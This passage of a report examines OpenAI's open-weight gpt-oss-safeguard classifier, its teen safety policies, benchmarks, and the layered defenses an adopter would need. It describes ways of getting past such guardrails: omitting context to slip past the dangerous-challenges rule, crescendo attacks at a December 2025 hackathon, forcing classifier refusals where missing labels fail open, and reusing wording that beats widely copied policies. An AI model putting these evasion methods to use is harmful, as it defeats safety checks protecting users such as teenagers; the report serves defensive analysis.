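The user guide mostly helps adopters write good policies. For example, OpenAI and ROOST recommend running a draft policy through the model to find definitions that are too broad. They also warn that each policy added to the same prompt makes the labels slightly less accurate.

OpenAI prepared its March 2026 teen safety policies with advice from Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, two organizations that work on young people's safety. The policies cover six subjects, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. OpenAI calls them a starting point and urges developers to combine them with other safeguards, such as user controls and monitoring.

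The dangerous challenges policy, for example, prohibits the question "Where can I buy Benadryl to try the challenge?" but allows "Where can I buy Benadryl?" This is sensible because most people who ask about an allergy medicine have an allergy. But a teenager can get past the rule by leaving out the reason, and only a check of the whole conversation could connect the question with an earlier message about the challenge.

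Chang, Jernite and Shen, in *Open Collaboration in Action*, describe the ROOST Model Community's December 2025 hackathon, which had 75 participants. Some teams tested policies written in languages other than English. Others attacked the models with methods such as crescendo attacks, in which a conversation starts harmlessly and gradually escalates. The organizers' account doesn't include success rates for these attacks, so it offers adopters little help in judging the risk. By the time of the hackathon, people were downloading gpt-oss-safeguard more than 40,000 times a month, though one company can account for many downloads.

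Independent benchmarks are more useful for judging a classifier's everyday performance than its security. For *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard and many competitors on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. It partnered with Nvidia, whose own classifiers are in the comparison, but says it did the analysis independently. The results show missed harmful prompts separately from blocked harmless ones, because a social platform may accept more misses than a medical service would.

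Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-safeguard one broad policy for all three datasets, so the results don't show how well it follows a company's own rules. The prompts were also fixed, whereas an attacker would keep changing them. Because the datasets date from 2023 and 2024, some classifiers may have been trained on the prompts.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found signs of this problem in ten public classifiers from other companies. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones. Young didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI says classifiers that reason from a policy are less limited by the details of their training. That would help with unfamiliar prompts, but an adopter should test this on new prompts of its own before relying on it.

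The University of California San Diego offers the smaller model to people who build applications on its AI service. In Triton AI's *Safety and security*, the university advises them to run the classifier before the main model, log the classifier's decisions without the sensitive text, have a person review high-impact actions, and plan for invalid or missing labels.

When Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard-20b whole policies to apply, it refused to answer in 4.0% of cases. If an application allows content whenever a label is missing, an attacker can get content through just by making the classifier refuse. Blocking unlabeled content prevents this, but it also blocks any harmless content that the classifier fails to label.

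### Whose idea of safety

John Thickstun, whom Nolan quotes, argued that any safety standard reflects the values of the organization that made it and the deficiencies of its models. If the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, he warned, "we risk institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety", and people may stop investigating what different sectors need.

Companies that adopt the classifier write their own policies for it. Vinay Rao, ROOST's chief technology officer, describes the design as "bring your own policies and definitions of harm". A religious forum and a sexual health clinic can give the same model opposite rules about explicit language.

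This answers much of the objection, but the model still has to interpret whatever the policy leaves vague, and OpenAI trained it to do that. One hackathon team looked for such built-in preferences by asking the model, without a policy, whether controversial statements were good. Companies' freedom to define harm may also be limited. Tests by Zhang and colleagues found low scores on policies written in invented terms. Real companies don't write such policies, but the scores suggest that the model works best with concepts it already knows.

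Many small companies will also copy a policy instead of writing one. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media praised the teen policies for setting a "meaningful safety floor" and hoped they would lead to more shared starting points across the industry. He welcomes some of the uniformity that worries Thickstun. For companies with no child safety expertise, a shared minimum is probably an improvement, as long as they adapt it to their own users. Copying also creates a security risk, because wording that gets past a popular policy may work against every company that copied it.

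### What an adopter would need to add

For Mavroudis's argument to apply to an adopter, other safeguards have to stop attempts that have already passed gpt-oss-safeguard. A small company could add some of these:

- A classifier that attackers can't download. This could be a hosted service, or a copy of gpt-oss-safeguard that the company retrains on its own examples and keeps private.
- A check on the chatbot's answers, made together with the conversation that led to them.
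- A guarded model that refuses prohibited requests itself. The company should give it the rules too, instead of leaving them all to the classifier.
- Limits on what the chatbot can read or do. It can't leak patient records that it has no access to, however clever the prompt.
- Account monitoring, so that staff can slow down or ban someone who keeps testing the rules and can search old conversations when they learn of a new attack.
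- Human review of unclear cases and of actions that would be hard to undo.
- Regular testing by someone with permission to attack the system, and someone with the time to repair what they find and install new versions of the model.

The game forum may need only a few of these, since it already has moderators and a missed advertisement does little harm. A service for teenagers needs most of them. Limiting the chatbot's access is often the best first step because it costs little and doesn't depend on recognizing an attack.

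OpenAI sometimes makes one of these layers a condition of access. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organizations can use OpenAI's new classifier for child sexual abuse material only if they have a way to review flagged content and report it to the authorized US clearinghouse. ROOST's free tool Coop lets even a small organization meet that requirement. OpenAI set no similar condition for gpt-oss-safeguard, and such a condition would be hard to enforce on a model that anyone can download.
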